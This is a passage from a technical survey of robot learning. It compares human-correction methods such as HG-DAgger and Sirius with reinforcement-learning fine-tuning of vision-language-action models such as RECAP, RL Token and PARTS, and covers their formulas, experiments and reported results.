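A planning program can label any state, but this is much harder for people. To label the box robot's states, a person would have to specify fourteen joint and gripper positions, 50 times a second, for a movement they aren't controlling. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to train a simple robot to separate one object from a cluster, both with ordinary demonstrations and with DAgger, in which they labelled the robot's movements afterwards. With 60 trajectories, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60 per cent of the time and those trained with DAgger 40 per cent. The participants' labels were often inconsistent, and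 many of the robot's trajectories spent a long time in states that a competent policy would never reach.

The same study found less need for DAgger when the policy could represent the expert's behaviour. In 100 simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert, DAgger clearly beat training on demonstrations when the policy was a linear classifier, but not when it was a deep decision tree. This fits Foster and colleagues' result that interaction has no general advantage when the policy class contains the expert.

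*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) traces the labelling problem to missing feedback. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and adjusts, but can't do this if the car never carries out the action. In one version of the original DAgger, either the expert or the policy is randomly given control at each step. A person then feels the wheel respond late or not at all, and tends to overcorrect.

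In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, a person watches the policy run, takes full control when it enters a dangerous situation, and hands control back once the situation is safe. Only the person's actions while in control are added to the training data. In simulated driving between parked cars, this method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the policy controlled the car more of the time. HG-DAgger also did better in tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, though these covered only five layouts. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's did each once, and HG-DAgger's did neither.

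Human takeovers make supervision easier, but the theoretical case for them is weaker. DAgger's proof requires the expert's action in every state the policy visits, including those just before a mistake. A takeover provides the right actions only once the person has control.

### What happens to one intervention

Suppose the box robot works normally for 40 seconds and then starts pressing a flap at an angle. Two seconds later the operator notices, takes over, spends five seconds straightening the flap and hands back control. HG-DAgger would add those five seconds to the training data and discard the rest of the run.

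*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system that learns more from the same run. It sorts all data into demonstrations, normal robot actions, interventions and the robot's actions just before an intervention. The operator took about two seconds to react, enough time for 15 robot actions, so Sirius gives the last 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero. Otherwise, behaviour cloning would teach the robot to press the flap at an angle. Sirius weights interventions to make up half of the training data, because they show what to do where the robot is weakest. Demonstrations keep their original share, and normal robot actions make up the rest.

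Each sample's weight is the desired share of its class divided by the actual share. The table works this out for an invented dataset.

| Part of the data | Share collected | Share in training | Weight per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot working normally | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Person in control | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The team tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, its success rate was 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on the real robot than that of the best earlier method, which also gave interventions extra weight but treated all other data alike. In simulation, removing any of the special weights made the policy worse. Raising the interventions' share above half also made it worse, probably because the training data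 became less varied.

Sirius also had to limit how much data it stored. In the simulated nut-assembly task, it kept only 500 of more than 3,000 trajectories, discarding those with the fewest interventions first. The resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on all the trajectories, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding trajectories at random or by age worked less well.

### Whole runs or corrections alone

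In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured how useful the robot's own part of a corrected run is for training. They tested a two-armed mobile robot on two difficult tasks, folding a cardboard box and putting a jacket on a hanger. The initial policy, trained on several hundred demonstrations that people recorded with grippers worn on their hands, made almost no progress. These recordings show how the grippers moved, but not the commands a robot needs to press hard enough on a surface.

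An operator then corrected the robot as it worked. In each of two rounds, the team collected 60 successful corrected runs per task, then retrained the policy from scratch. The scores below are average progress through the two tasks, with 20 trials per task.

| Training data | Before corrections | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations and whole corrected runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
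| Human demonstrations and interventions only | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| Whole corrected runs only | | | 73.4% |

Keeping the whole run added 10 points by the second round. Even when a person could have supplied better actions, the robot's own are useful because they show a complete path through the task from states the robot actually reaches. This is consistent with Sirius, which also keeps most robot actions. Liu, Tao and colleagues didn't test whether removing the last seconds before each takeover would help further.

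The jump from 7 to 80 per cent is weaker evidence for corrections than it looks, because the corrected runs also supplied the robot's true commands, which the original demonstrations lacked. A set of 120 ordinary robot demonstrations per task might have closed much of the gap too, but the study includes no such comparison. Liu, Tao and colleagues argue that successful robot demonstrations of these tasks are often hard to collect without a policy that already makes roughly the right movements. Working in rounds also lets the operator correct later stages of the task once the robot can reach them.

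### Correcting a robot with words

Taking over a two-armed robot requires special controls and practice, whereas anyone can say "move a bit to the left". *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from such remarks. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses the camera images to produce a short instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy turns it into movement. When a person speaks, their words immediately replace the high-level policy's instruction. The system stores the remark with the images and later trains the high-level policy to produce the same instruction itself.

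Shi and colleagues' method also stores images from the two seconds before the person spoke. Sirius ignores this period because the label there is the robot's own bad action. Shi and colleagues can use it because they pair the images with the person's instruction, which would have been useful two seconds earlier.

The team tested the robot on packing a bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials per evaluation. Live spoken corrections raised success rates at the stages of bag packing by 25 to 50 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the robot kept most of that gain without spoken corrections, scoring 20 to 45 points above the original policy. It had begun to generate its own instructions to open the gripper wider or wiggle an object that was caught on the bag.

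This success depends on the low-level policy, which stays fixed after its initial training. The operators had deliberately demonstrated and narrated corrective movements, so the policy had already learned what "move the left arm towards me" meant. The robot still failed often, even when a person gave it live instructions. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from better low-level skills, because instructions can't produce a movement that the low-level policy can't make.

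In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) examined an even smaller correction, given to a policy whose weights never change. They ran π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on 90 simulated tasks outside the models' fine-tuning set and sorted the failures by instruction.

| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instruction | Takes the wrong bowl when asked for "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
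| Wrong object recognised | Takes a can when asked for milk | 25% | 22% |
| Movement slightly off | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23% | 22% |
| Plan abandoned | Completes one step and stops | 5% | 7% |

The method can repair only movements that are slightly off. After watching a failed run, a person writes something like "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds a small correction to the policy's actions during that window. The policy does everything else, and later runs of the same task reuse the correction.

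After the team moved a real robot arm's base, one corrective sentence per failing set of ten trials raised pick-and-place successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two setups with familiar objects. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 in 30 because the policy never got past the first step. In simulation, retrying with a correction turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on familiar tasks, but only 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The study didn't test retries without corrections, so some of these might have succeeded anyway.

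When the team applied the push to all 50 runs of a microwave task, it rescued five of the nine failures but made eight of the 41 successes fail. A fixed correction works best if the robot makes the same mistake every time. GPT-5 mini also had difficulty judging the size and timing of mistakes. Using the same videos, it wrote corrections in the same format, but rescued no runs in up to ten attempts.

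The table of failures describes what this type of correction can repair. Words can do more if the policy can follow them. A person can't indicate "the other bowl" with a push, but Shi and colleagues' robot could respond to "pick up the sponge again" because its training included that skill. Words can choose among skills the robot has, or adjust how far and when it moves, but they can't supply a missing skill. They are also a poor way to describe a precise three-dimensional path with the right rotation and speed.

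For such movements, pointing or drawing is easier. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, let a person mark a target or draw a path on the camera image, or give a rough direction. A small model, trained on 500 recordings of the robot moving, turns this input into a draft chunk of actions a. The software then mixes the draft with random noise ε,

z = (1 − γ)a + γε

and the robot's own diffusion or flow-matching policy removes the noise. At γ = 0 the robot follows the draft exactly, and at γ = 1 the policy ignores it. The software raises γ from one chunk to the next, so the person's input dominates at first and the policy gradually takes over the fine detail. (The full method adjusts the noise to make this transition smoother.)

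Zou and colleagues used the guided runs for two to three rounds of DAgger. Average success for π0.5 on three real tasks rose by 15.5 per cent, and human inputs per run fell from 2.86 to 1.60. Six first-time users, given a five-minute introduction, got about as far through a bread-insertion task as experienced users but had to step in more often.

An explanation can also make a physical correction more widely useful. If a person moves the gripper away from a cup's rim, the recording doesn't show whether the problem was the rim, the cup's contents or something behind the cup. *OopsieRecover* (2026) combines a takeover with a spoken or written explanation, and a vision-language model proposes a general lesson. With five to eight corrections per task, average progress on real tasks was 61.0 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. The corrections also carried over to new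 objects and scenes.

### The operator's time

Interventions usually become rarer as the policy improves. In *I3L* (2026), three operators of differing experience each corrected a robot for 75 episodes as it hung mugs. The share of time under human control fell from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent for one operator, from 16.1 to 11.8 for another, and from 16.4 to 14.7 for the third. Each figure is an average over all rounds up to that point, so the shares in the later rounds alone were lower. *DeMaVLA* (2026), which applies HG-DAgger to folding clothes, treats the intervention rate as a practical sign of whether to collect more corrections.

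The intervention rate understates the labour cost. An operator who controls the robot for 12 per cent of an eight-hour shift steers it for about an hour and watches it for the other seven, so the company pays for the full shift until the robot can work unwatched. The rate can also fall because the operator has grown used to how the robot behaves and tolerates more. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues used one operator per task and warn that this person's skill and tolerance for risk may have influenced their results.

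One remedy is for the robot to call for help. HG-DAgger trains several networks, measures how much their outputs disagree, and sets an alarm threshold based on the disagreement when people took over. In simulation, policies that started from situations above the threshold collided 12 times as often per metre as those that started below it. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but an alarm like this could let one person supervise several robots. It would also have to catch mistakes the robot makes without hesitation, such as taking the wrong bowl.

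Other teams collect corrections without a robot. *HIL-UMI* (2026) argues that the cost of robots and operators limits how many people can give corrections at once, and *SteerUMI* (2026) moves the entire collection process to handheld grippers. This makes corrections cheaper, but a person's hand doesn't reproduce the robot's errors in tracking a target or pushing against a surface. Pixel-UMI's first policy also learned from wearable grippers, and it needed corrections on the real robot for this kind of surface contact.

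### Late, clumsy and inconsistent corrections

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight people correct a simulated robot, using about 200,000 recorded steps. People stepped in when the robot had made no progress for a while, whereas many algorithms assume that they step in as soon as it takes a bad action. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. A fixed two-second cut like Sirius's may therefore remove too little, because the decision that caused the trouble can come much earlier.

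The corrections were worse than human demonstrations and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, for example grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Copying them can make the policy switch between two incompatible plans.

The robot's hardware can also make corrections less reliable. *ROVE* (2026) reports hesitant and sometimes wrong interventions on humanoid robots, which are difficult to take over when they are close to failing. With a robot hand, the operator's fingers rarely match the position of the robot's at takeover. According to *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the robot's hand then jumps to match the operator's, and the jump is recorded as if it were part of the correction.

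Zou and colleagues found that even successful guided runs could contain shaking, repeated grasps and long detours. Filtering the runs helps with some of these problems. The team compared training on 20 successful runs chosen at random with training on 20 that were close to expert demonstrations and not much longer. The selected runs gave better results on all three tasks.

Q-OIL instead treats a correction as a suggestion to explore. It uses reinforcement learning and adds a bonus to the reward whenever a person is in control, which makes the policy more likely to try similar actions. An ordinary value function would spread this bonus backwards to the situations before the takeover, so the robot could learn to get stuck in order to be rescued. To prevent this, the method learns two value functions. One estimates the task reward alone, and the other adds the bonus only for the current step:

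target value = task reward + bonus + γ × (task-only value of the next state)

where γ is the discount factor. As interventions become rarer, the bonus loses its influence. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

### Doing better than the person who corrects

Copying corrections is still imitation, so the policy is still limited by the demonstrator's skill. *BEE* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by distinguishing the parts of a correction that matter from those that can vary. If people always lower the gripper to the same height but move it sideways by varying amounts, the height probably matters and the sideways position probably doesn't. The method learns how consistent corrections are in each direction and uses this to constrain reinforcement learning. It averaged 91.2 per cent in tests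 on real and simulated tasks, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 per cent for two other reinforcement learning methods with the same amount of online data.

Corrections alone also leave much of a robot's experience unused. HG-DAgger ignores every run that needed no help. Sirius copies such runs, but gives their actions the same weight whether the robot took two minutes or four to finish a box. Because the operator rescues every failing run, the data contain no complete failures from which a value function could learn what to avoid. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues found that an offline reinforcement learning method trained on Sirius's data did worse than their weighted copying. HIL-SERL and RECAP combine human takeovers with rewards for the robot's own attempts, so the robot can also learn from how those attempts turn out.

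## Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts

Engineers who train a robot on the results of its own attempts have to decide how much of the policy to update. RECAP, the method behind the π\*0.6 model from November 2025, retrains the whole vision-language-action model. RL Token, published by the same company in March 2026, freezes the model and trains a small separate network to adjust the model's actions.

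### How RECAP scores each action

A round of RECAP starts with the current policy attempting the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes. Amin and colleagues add recordings of these attempts to their existing data for the task, including the original demonstrations.

They then train the value function, a separate network that resembles the policy but has a smaller backbone of 670 million parameters. From the images and the instruction, it predicts how much of the task remains, on a scale from −1 to 0. Zero means finished, and failures lie at the bottom. The network divides this scale into 201 bins and outputs a probability for each one. Training is ordinary classification, in which the right answer for each moment of a recording is the bin containing the return that the attempt went on to earn. The value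 is the average over the bins,

V(o) = Σ_b p(b | o) · v(b)

where v(b) is the position of bin b on the scale.

Suppose the network gives a half-folded box an 80 per cent chance of being finished soon, which has a value of −0.2, and a 20 per cent chance of failure, which has a value of −1. The expected value is −0.36. If a flap then tears and the predicted chance of failure rises to 60 per cent, the expected value drops immediately to −0.68, even though the person labels the attempt only at the end.

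Because the value function is trained on final outcomes, it describes the average behaviour of every source of data, including people and older policies, rather than the latest policy alone. Amin and colleagues accept this because the method proved simple and reliable, but they suggest that a more elaborate off-policy estimate might work better.

### Training on good and bad actions together

The software next computes the advantage of every action, looking 50 steps (one second) ahead. It marks an action as improving if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team usually sets so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data passes. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they let only about 10 per cent pass. An operator's corrections always count as improving, whatever the value function predicts.

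The mark goes into the policy's input as a short piece of text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the same losses as in behaviour cloning. For the flow-matching part, the loss becomes

‖v(A(τ), τ, o, I; θ) − (A − ε)‖²

where I is the mark and the other symbols are the same as for π0. When the robot works, the software always supplies the positive mark.

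Suppose half the recorded presses on a flap are near the hinge and half are near the edge. The value function marks 60 per cent of the hinge presses as improving, but only 20 per cent of the edge presses. Of the presses marked as improving, 75 per cent are near the hinge. A policy that has learned to reproduce the data will therefore press near the hinge 75 per cent of the time when its input contains that mark, up from 50 per cent without it.

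The general rule is

π_new(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) · [π_ref(a | I, o) / π_ref(a | o)]^β

where π_ref is the mixture of people and policies that produced the data, and I here means the positive mark. With β = 1 the rule reduces to π_ref(a | I, o), which is just the policy with the mark in its input. A larger β exaggerates the difference that the mark makes. With β = 2, the share of hinge presses rises to 90 per cent. To make this possible, training leaves the mark out 30 per cent of the time, so that the same network also learns how the data look without it. Amin and colleagues sometimes use values between 1.5 and 2.5, and warn that high values can produce overly aggressive movements.

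PPO, a policy-gradient method, compares the probability of an action before and after an update, and that probability is hard to calculate for a flow-matching model. RECAP avoids this calculation because it only has to predict velocities for recorded actions. Policy gradients are still possible on such models. *OGPO* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a whole policy by applying a PPO-like update to the steps that turn noise into actions.

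Another alternative, advantage-weighted regression, trains the policy to copy both good and bad actions but gives the bad ones a low weight, so it makes little use of failures. RECAP trains on bad actions at full weight and marks them as negative. But the mark has only two values, so tearing a flap and wasting half a second can get the same mark.

The new policy provably improves on π_ref if the advantages are correct. However, π_ref includes old policies and slow demonstrations, so a policy could beat it and still be worse than the latest version.

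### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and *throughput*, the number of successes per hour. The table lists the data from practice and the main results.

| Task | Time limit | Data from practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 s | 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 unaided attempts, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
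| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 unaided attempts, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Fold, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after two rounds; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The baseline is the same model after pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any practice. It already outperformed π0.5, π0.6 and a version of π\*0.6 that had not yet been fine-tuned. After practice, success rates reached 90 per cent or more on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

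Most of the rise in throughput must come from speed. Raising the espresso robot's success rate from 80 to 90 per cent at the same speed would halve its failures but increase its throughput by only an eighth. The time penalty in the reward and the high threshold for counting an action as an improvement both favour fast movements. Corrections contribute less, because operators struggle to improve subtle features such as overall speed.

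The T-shirt task is the clearest evidence for learning by trial and error, since no operator corrected the robot. On the other tasks, the experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the corrections. It also had no baseline in which operators spent the same hours recording new demonstrations, so the results don't show that practice was the best use of their time.

Amin and colleagues compared ways of using the same data. On the T-shirt task, PPO and advantage-weighted regression barely improved on the starting policy, and both had far lower throughput than RECAP. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but its policies were slow. For PPO, the team had to approximate the missing probabilities and keep each update very small. PPO works best with fresh rollouts after every few updates, which a real robot can't supply, so the test was hard for PPO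 but realistic.

In another test, the team laid a T-shirt flat in a way that usually made the robot fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text, this needed no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected attempts alongside about 1,000 unaided ones.

RECAP's "iterated offline" updates are infrequent. A round of box practice has 960 attempts. If each took the full ten minutes, three robots would work for 53 hours before the policy changed. Amin and colleagues then retrain both networks from the pretrained checkpoint instead of the latest one, which keeps small errors from accumulating over the rounds. Earlier practice therefore affects the new policy only through the stored data. They chose batches for convenience and suggest continuous updates as future work.

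### A small learner beside a frozen model

Updating billions of parameters every few minutes is slow, and a few minutes of practice contain little information. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the large model to interpret the images and generate candidate movements, and trains only a small network to improve on them.

For each task, Xu and colleagues first fine-tune π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations. The model's last layer holds a separate list of features for every part of its input, which is far too much for a small network to learn from quickly. They therefore add an *encoder* that compresses these features into one short list of numbers, the RL token, and a *decoder* that is trained to rebuild the original features from the token. Training both to minimise the rebuilding error forces the token to keep the important information. The VLA and the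 encoder then stay frozen.

The small learner has two parts. The *critic* estimates Q(x, a), the return the robot can expect if it executes chunk a in situation x. The situation x consists of the RL token and the robot's own position readings. The *actor* outputs the chunk that the robot executes. A chunk covers ten steps, or a fifth of a second, and contains 140 numbers for two arms. For three of the four tasks, each part is a network with two layers of 256 units.

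The critic learns from a target made of the rewards during the chunk and its own estimate for what follows:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰ Q(x′, a′)

where x′ is the situation after the chunk and a′ is the actor's next chunk. The only reward is 1 when the operator signals success. The actor receives the chunk ã that the VLA proposes and minimises

−Q(x, a) + k‖a − ã‖²

The first term favours chunks the critic rates highly, and the second pulls the actor towards the VLA's proposal. If the critic predicts that each millimetre further left adds 0.02 to the chance of success, and k is 0.01 per square millimetre, the best correction is one millimetre. If k is ten times smaller, the best correction is ten millimetres. The pull matters most at the start, when the critic's predictions are close to random.

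The actor receives the VLA's proposal as input and is penalized for deviating from it, so it could copy the VLA indefinitely. Training therefore hides the proposal half the time, so that the actor has to learn to produce a useful chunk by itself.

The system stores every chunk from the VLA, the actor or an operator, and the learner trains on this data while the robot keeps working. The software starts a new training example at every other step, which gives about 25 examples per second of movement. Unlike RECAP's policy, this policy changes many times within an hour.

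### Four tasks that need precision

Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver, threading a zip tie through its lock, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. The screwdriver's tip was ten centimetres from the gripper, so a one-degree tilt moved the tip by almost two millimetres.

The learner practised only the *critical phase* of each task, the 5 to 20 seconds in which the VLA most often slowed down or failed. The frozen VLA did the rest, and an operator decided when to hand control to the learner. A final round of fine-tuning can teach the VLA to make that decision itself. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets and other delays.

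In the critical phase of the screw task, the success rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent. Performance on zip ties also improved greatly. The VLA was already reliable at inserting the Ethernet cable and the charger, but the robot became two to three times as fast at it. Success rates were lower on the whole task because the robot also made mistakes in picking up and positioning the objects, but the learner still raised them by 40 per cent for screws and 60 per cent for zip ties.

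On the Ethernet task, half of the learner's attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA tended to approach the port, back off and try again. After practice, the robot usually pushed the connector in with one movement. If the connector caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it until it went in. No demonstration contained the wiggle, which is direct evidence that practice can find a technique that copying would not.

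Xu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. Removing the pull towards the VLA's proposal hurt performance most. Replacing the RL token with features from a standard image-recognition network halved the throughput. With single actions instead of chunks, the learner couldn't reliably match the VLA it started from. Information about a success passes back through the learner's estimates one step at a time, and a ten-second insertion has 500 steps with single actions but only 50 with chunks.

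### HIL-SERL, DSRL and PLD

HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the forerunner of this approach. It also trains a small actor and critic on demonstrations, human takeovers and the robot's own attempts, but it doesn't build on a VLA. Its image features come from a network pretrained for ordinary computer vision, and the policy has to learn the movements from the task's own data.

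DSRL, from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changes the noise that a frozen diffusion or flow-matching policy starts from. The frozen policy turns each noise sample into a particular action, so a small network can choose the action by choosing the noise. The learning algorithm treats the frozen policy as part of the environment and doesn't need to compute gradients through it. Lee and colleagues trained their drawer-opening robot with DSRL. A robot trained this way can only make movements that the frozen policy could already generate, which keeps exploration safe but limits how far the robot can improve.

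*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) describes PLD (Probe, Learn, Distill), which adds a small correction, called a *residual*, to the VLA's action. Small networks first learn to produce these corrections by reinforcement learning while the VLA stays frozen. The robot then records attempts that use these networks, mostly starting from situations the VLA often reaches by itself. Finally, the VLA trains on the recordings by supervised learning, so the small networks are no longer needed.

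Xu and colleagues compared RL Token with all three methods on the Ethernet task, using the same amount of data. HIL-SERL and PLD both failed to learn it. Both methods choose one action at a time. The robot in this comparison took 50 actions a second, whereas the original HIL-SERL robot took ten and moved within a restricted box. DSRL succeeded about as often as RL Token but was much slower. A DAgger policy trained on the human corrections from the same experiment was also much slower.

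### Practising only the weak steps

A long task can fail because of one or two weak steps. If five steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time and a sixth succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds in 39 per cent of attempts. Raising the sixth step to 90 per cent brings the total to 70 per cent. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a system called PARTS to improve such weak steps. It keeps π0.5 frozen after fine-tuning and trains a separate residual, with its own success signal, for each one.

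People identify the weak steps and specify which parts of the action a residual may change and by how much. In one task, a two-armed robot sorted plastic bricks by colour. The bricks in its demonstrations had been larger, so it often didn't close its grippers far enough. The residuals could change only how far each gripper closed. After 17 minutes of practice, the share of bricks the robot sorted in time rose from 54 to 82 per cent.

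In a second task, the robot opened a charging case, inserted two earbuds and closed it. Success rose from 10 to 40 per cent, according to the averages in the paper. In the third, a single arm moved a cable from one router to another, and success rose from 50 to 95 per cent after 29 minutes. The residual was trained only to plug the cable in, since the VLA could already unplug it.

Su and colleagues often restarted earbud practice from nearly the same position, so a residual could learn a correction that worked only there. They therefore paused at intervals to train new networks on all the stored successes and a random share of the failures, then loaded the new networks onto the robot. Without this step, success at the earbud task fell.

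PARTS switches control more flexibly than RL Token, which hands control to its learner once and leaves it there until the end. PARTS returns control to the VLA after each weak step, so the same residual can help with all ten bricks.

### Whole-model and small-module updates compared

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested both designs from the same starting policy, with conflicting results. Su and colleagues found that updating the model made it worse, while Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, found that updating the model made the robot succeed every time.

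Both studies use *EXPO-FT* (2026) as their whole-model method. At each decision, the VLA proposes several action chunks, a small network edits them, and a critic picks the best of the originals and the edits. The VLA then trains on the executed chunks with its usual flow-matching loss. Imitating the actions the critic picked improves the VLA's own proposals, so this method also avoids policy gradients on the large model.

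| Method | What changes in the VLA | Su and colleagues: moving a cable | Jia and colleagues: average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | | 50% | 53% |
| DSRL | Nothing | 65% | 78% |
| RL Token | Nothing | 70% | 82% |
| PARTS | Nothing | 95% | Not tested |
| EXPO-FT | All transformer layers | 20% | 100% |
| EXPO-FT restricted to one layer | One layer | Not tested | 100% |

The two studies used EXPO-FT under very different conditions. Jia and colleagues let an operator take over during training, as the method's designers intended. Su and colleagues allowed no takeovers and gave a reward only at the end of the whole cable task, and the robot sometimes lost its ability to unplug the cable, which it had done reliably before. Together, the results suggest that updating the whole model works well with frequent successes and human help, but can harm performance when the only signal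 is an occasional reward. Guo and colleagues' PPO experiment, where performance fell in four of five tasks, fits this pattern.

Each team also found that its own method performed best. Three of the five researchers on Jia and colleagues' paper had worked on EXPO-FT, and Su and colleagues had to rebuild RL Token from its published description. The cable test had only 20 trials per method, so chance may also explain part of the differences.

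The last two rows differ only in the number of trainable weights. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials of each task whether the team used the full update or trained a single layer, which contained about 24 million weights, 1 per cent of the total. Thirty successes in 30 trials are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. On five simulated tasks, the best single layers also did about as well as the full update, but the choice of layer mattered. On one task, success ranged from 88 to 95 per cent for layers in the action expert and from 49 to 93 per cent for layers in the vision-language backbone.

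A small update can therefore change the VLA's own behaviour. In Jia and colleagues' simulations, the VLA kept improving even when tested without the editing network and the critic. Size alone can't explain why DSRL and RL Token did worse. One likely reason is that their frozen model keeps making the same flawed proposals, though DSRL also received no human takeovers in that test.

#### Data needed

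RL Token, PARTS and EXPO-FT improve within minutes or a few hours, whereas RECAP needs hundreds of long attempts. EXPO-FT updates the whole model and needed an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data per task, so fast learning doesn't require training only a small module. The length of the practised segment matters more than whether training updates a small module or the whole model. A robot repeating a ten-second insertion can make up to 360 attempts an hour, not counting resets, compared with six full-length attempts at a box. With the shorter segment, success also comes sooner after the actions that caused it.

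RECAP can improve every stage of a job, including ones nobody had identified as weak. In a factory, picking up, folding, labelling and stacking each sheet all affect throughput, and PARTS would need a separate description and success test for each step.

#### Stability

With a frozen VLA, engineers can restore the original behaviour by switching off the small learner. PARTS starts with residuals of zero, so the robot at first behaves exactly as before. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) adds a gate that uses the residual only when the critic predicts a sufficient benefit and otherwise runs the VLA alone. How well this protects the robot depends on how accurate the critic is.

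RECAP's main protections are its supervised loss and restarting from the pretrained checkpoint in each round. Even so, throughput on the box task fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

Partial updates can also be staggered. *TEMPO* (Liu and Yang, 2026) freezes the backbone and updates the action expert more often than the layer that feeds it, so that the expert's inputs don't change faster than it can adapt. On a benchmark with five instructions in a row, the robot completed all five in 81.7 per cent of runs, compared with 77.8 per cent before training and 78.7 per cent when the expert and the layer trained together. These success rates don't measure whether an update also damages skills outside the practised task.

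#### Generality

Most of these methods train a policy for a single task. RECAP fine-tunes a separate model for each task. RL Token trains a separate actor and critic for each task, and leaves the instruction out of the RL token because the instruction doesn't change within a task. A residual that learns to close a gripper further on small bricks has no obvious use in folding laundry.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that practising many tasks at once also helped with new tasks, and that the benefit grew with the number and variety of practice tasks. It compared copying successful attempts, using a critic to choose the best of several proposed actions, and training the policy towards actions that the critic rated highly. Both methods that used a critic did much better on new tasks than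 copying successes.

Using the critic to choose among the VLA's proposals helped with unseen tasks even though the VLA's weights stayed frozen, because the critic had learned from many other tasks. Training the VLA with OGPO helped significantly more. A shared critic therefore seems important for generality, and updating the VLA makes better use of it. Korniak and colleagues also found it crucial that the practice tasks required different strategies.

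### When the model can't do the task at all

All of these methods work best when the starting policy sometimes succeeds. If it never succeeds, a critic trained only on its attempts cannot learn to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Korniak and colleagues assume that the starting policy has some success on its tasks.

The methods fail in different ways beyond that point. DSRL can't help if no noise produces the right movement. PARTS is restricted to corrections within its limits, and closing the gripper further won't help a robot that is reaching for the wrong brick. RL Token can in principle move further from the VLA's proposal, but its actor explores with small random variations, and the pull toward that proposal discourages large changes.

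RECAP has no special exploration method either. It relies on the randomness already in the policy and on operators to demonstrate what the robot wouldn't try. Corrections always carry the positive mark, so the robot can learn a missing skill from them, but it does so by imitation. RL Token treats takeovers similarly. When a person takes control, the software stores their action in place of the VLA's proposal, which pulls the actor towards what the person did.

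HIL-SERL doesn't depend on a VLA, so it isn't limited by a poor one, but it needs demonstrations and human takeovers to achieve its first successes. The newer methods need demonstrations too. Jia and colleagues recorded 10 or 20 for each real task, and Su and colleagues used between 100 and 500. If the VLA can't do a task at all, imitation is still the practical first step.

Splitting the task into stages can make that step smaller. If a robot succeeds a quarter of the time at each of three stages, a reward given only at the end of the task would come about once in 64 attempts. If the robot practised a single stage, it would succeed about once in four attempts. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the weak steps all started with success rates above 25 per cent.

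### What people still supply

The robot generates its own attempts, but people still do much of the work around them.

| Method | Takeovers and switching | Success labels | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Operators correct some attempts, but none in the T-shirt task | People | People |
| RL Token | A person hands over in every training attempt; corrections are optional | People | People |
| HIL-SERL | A person intervenes throughout training | A person or a trained detector | People |
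| DSRL | None | People | People |
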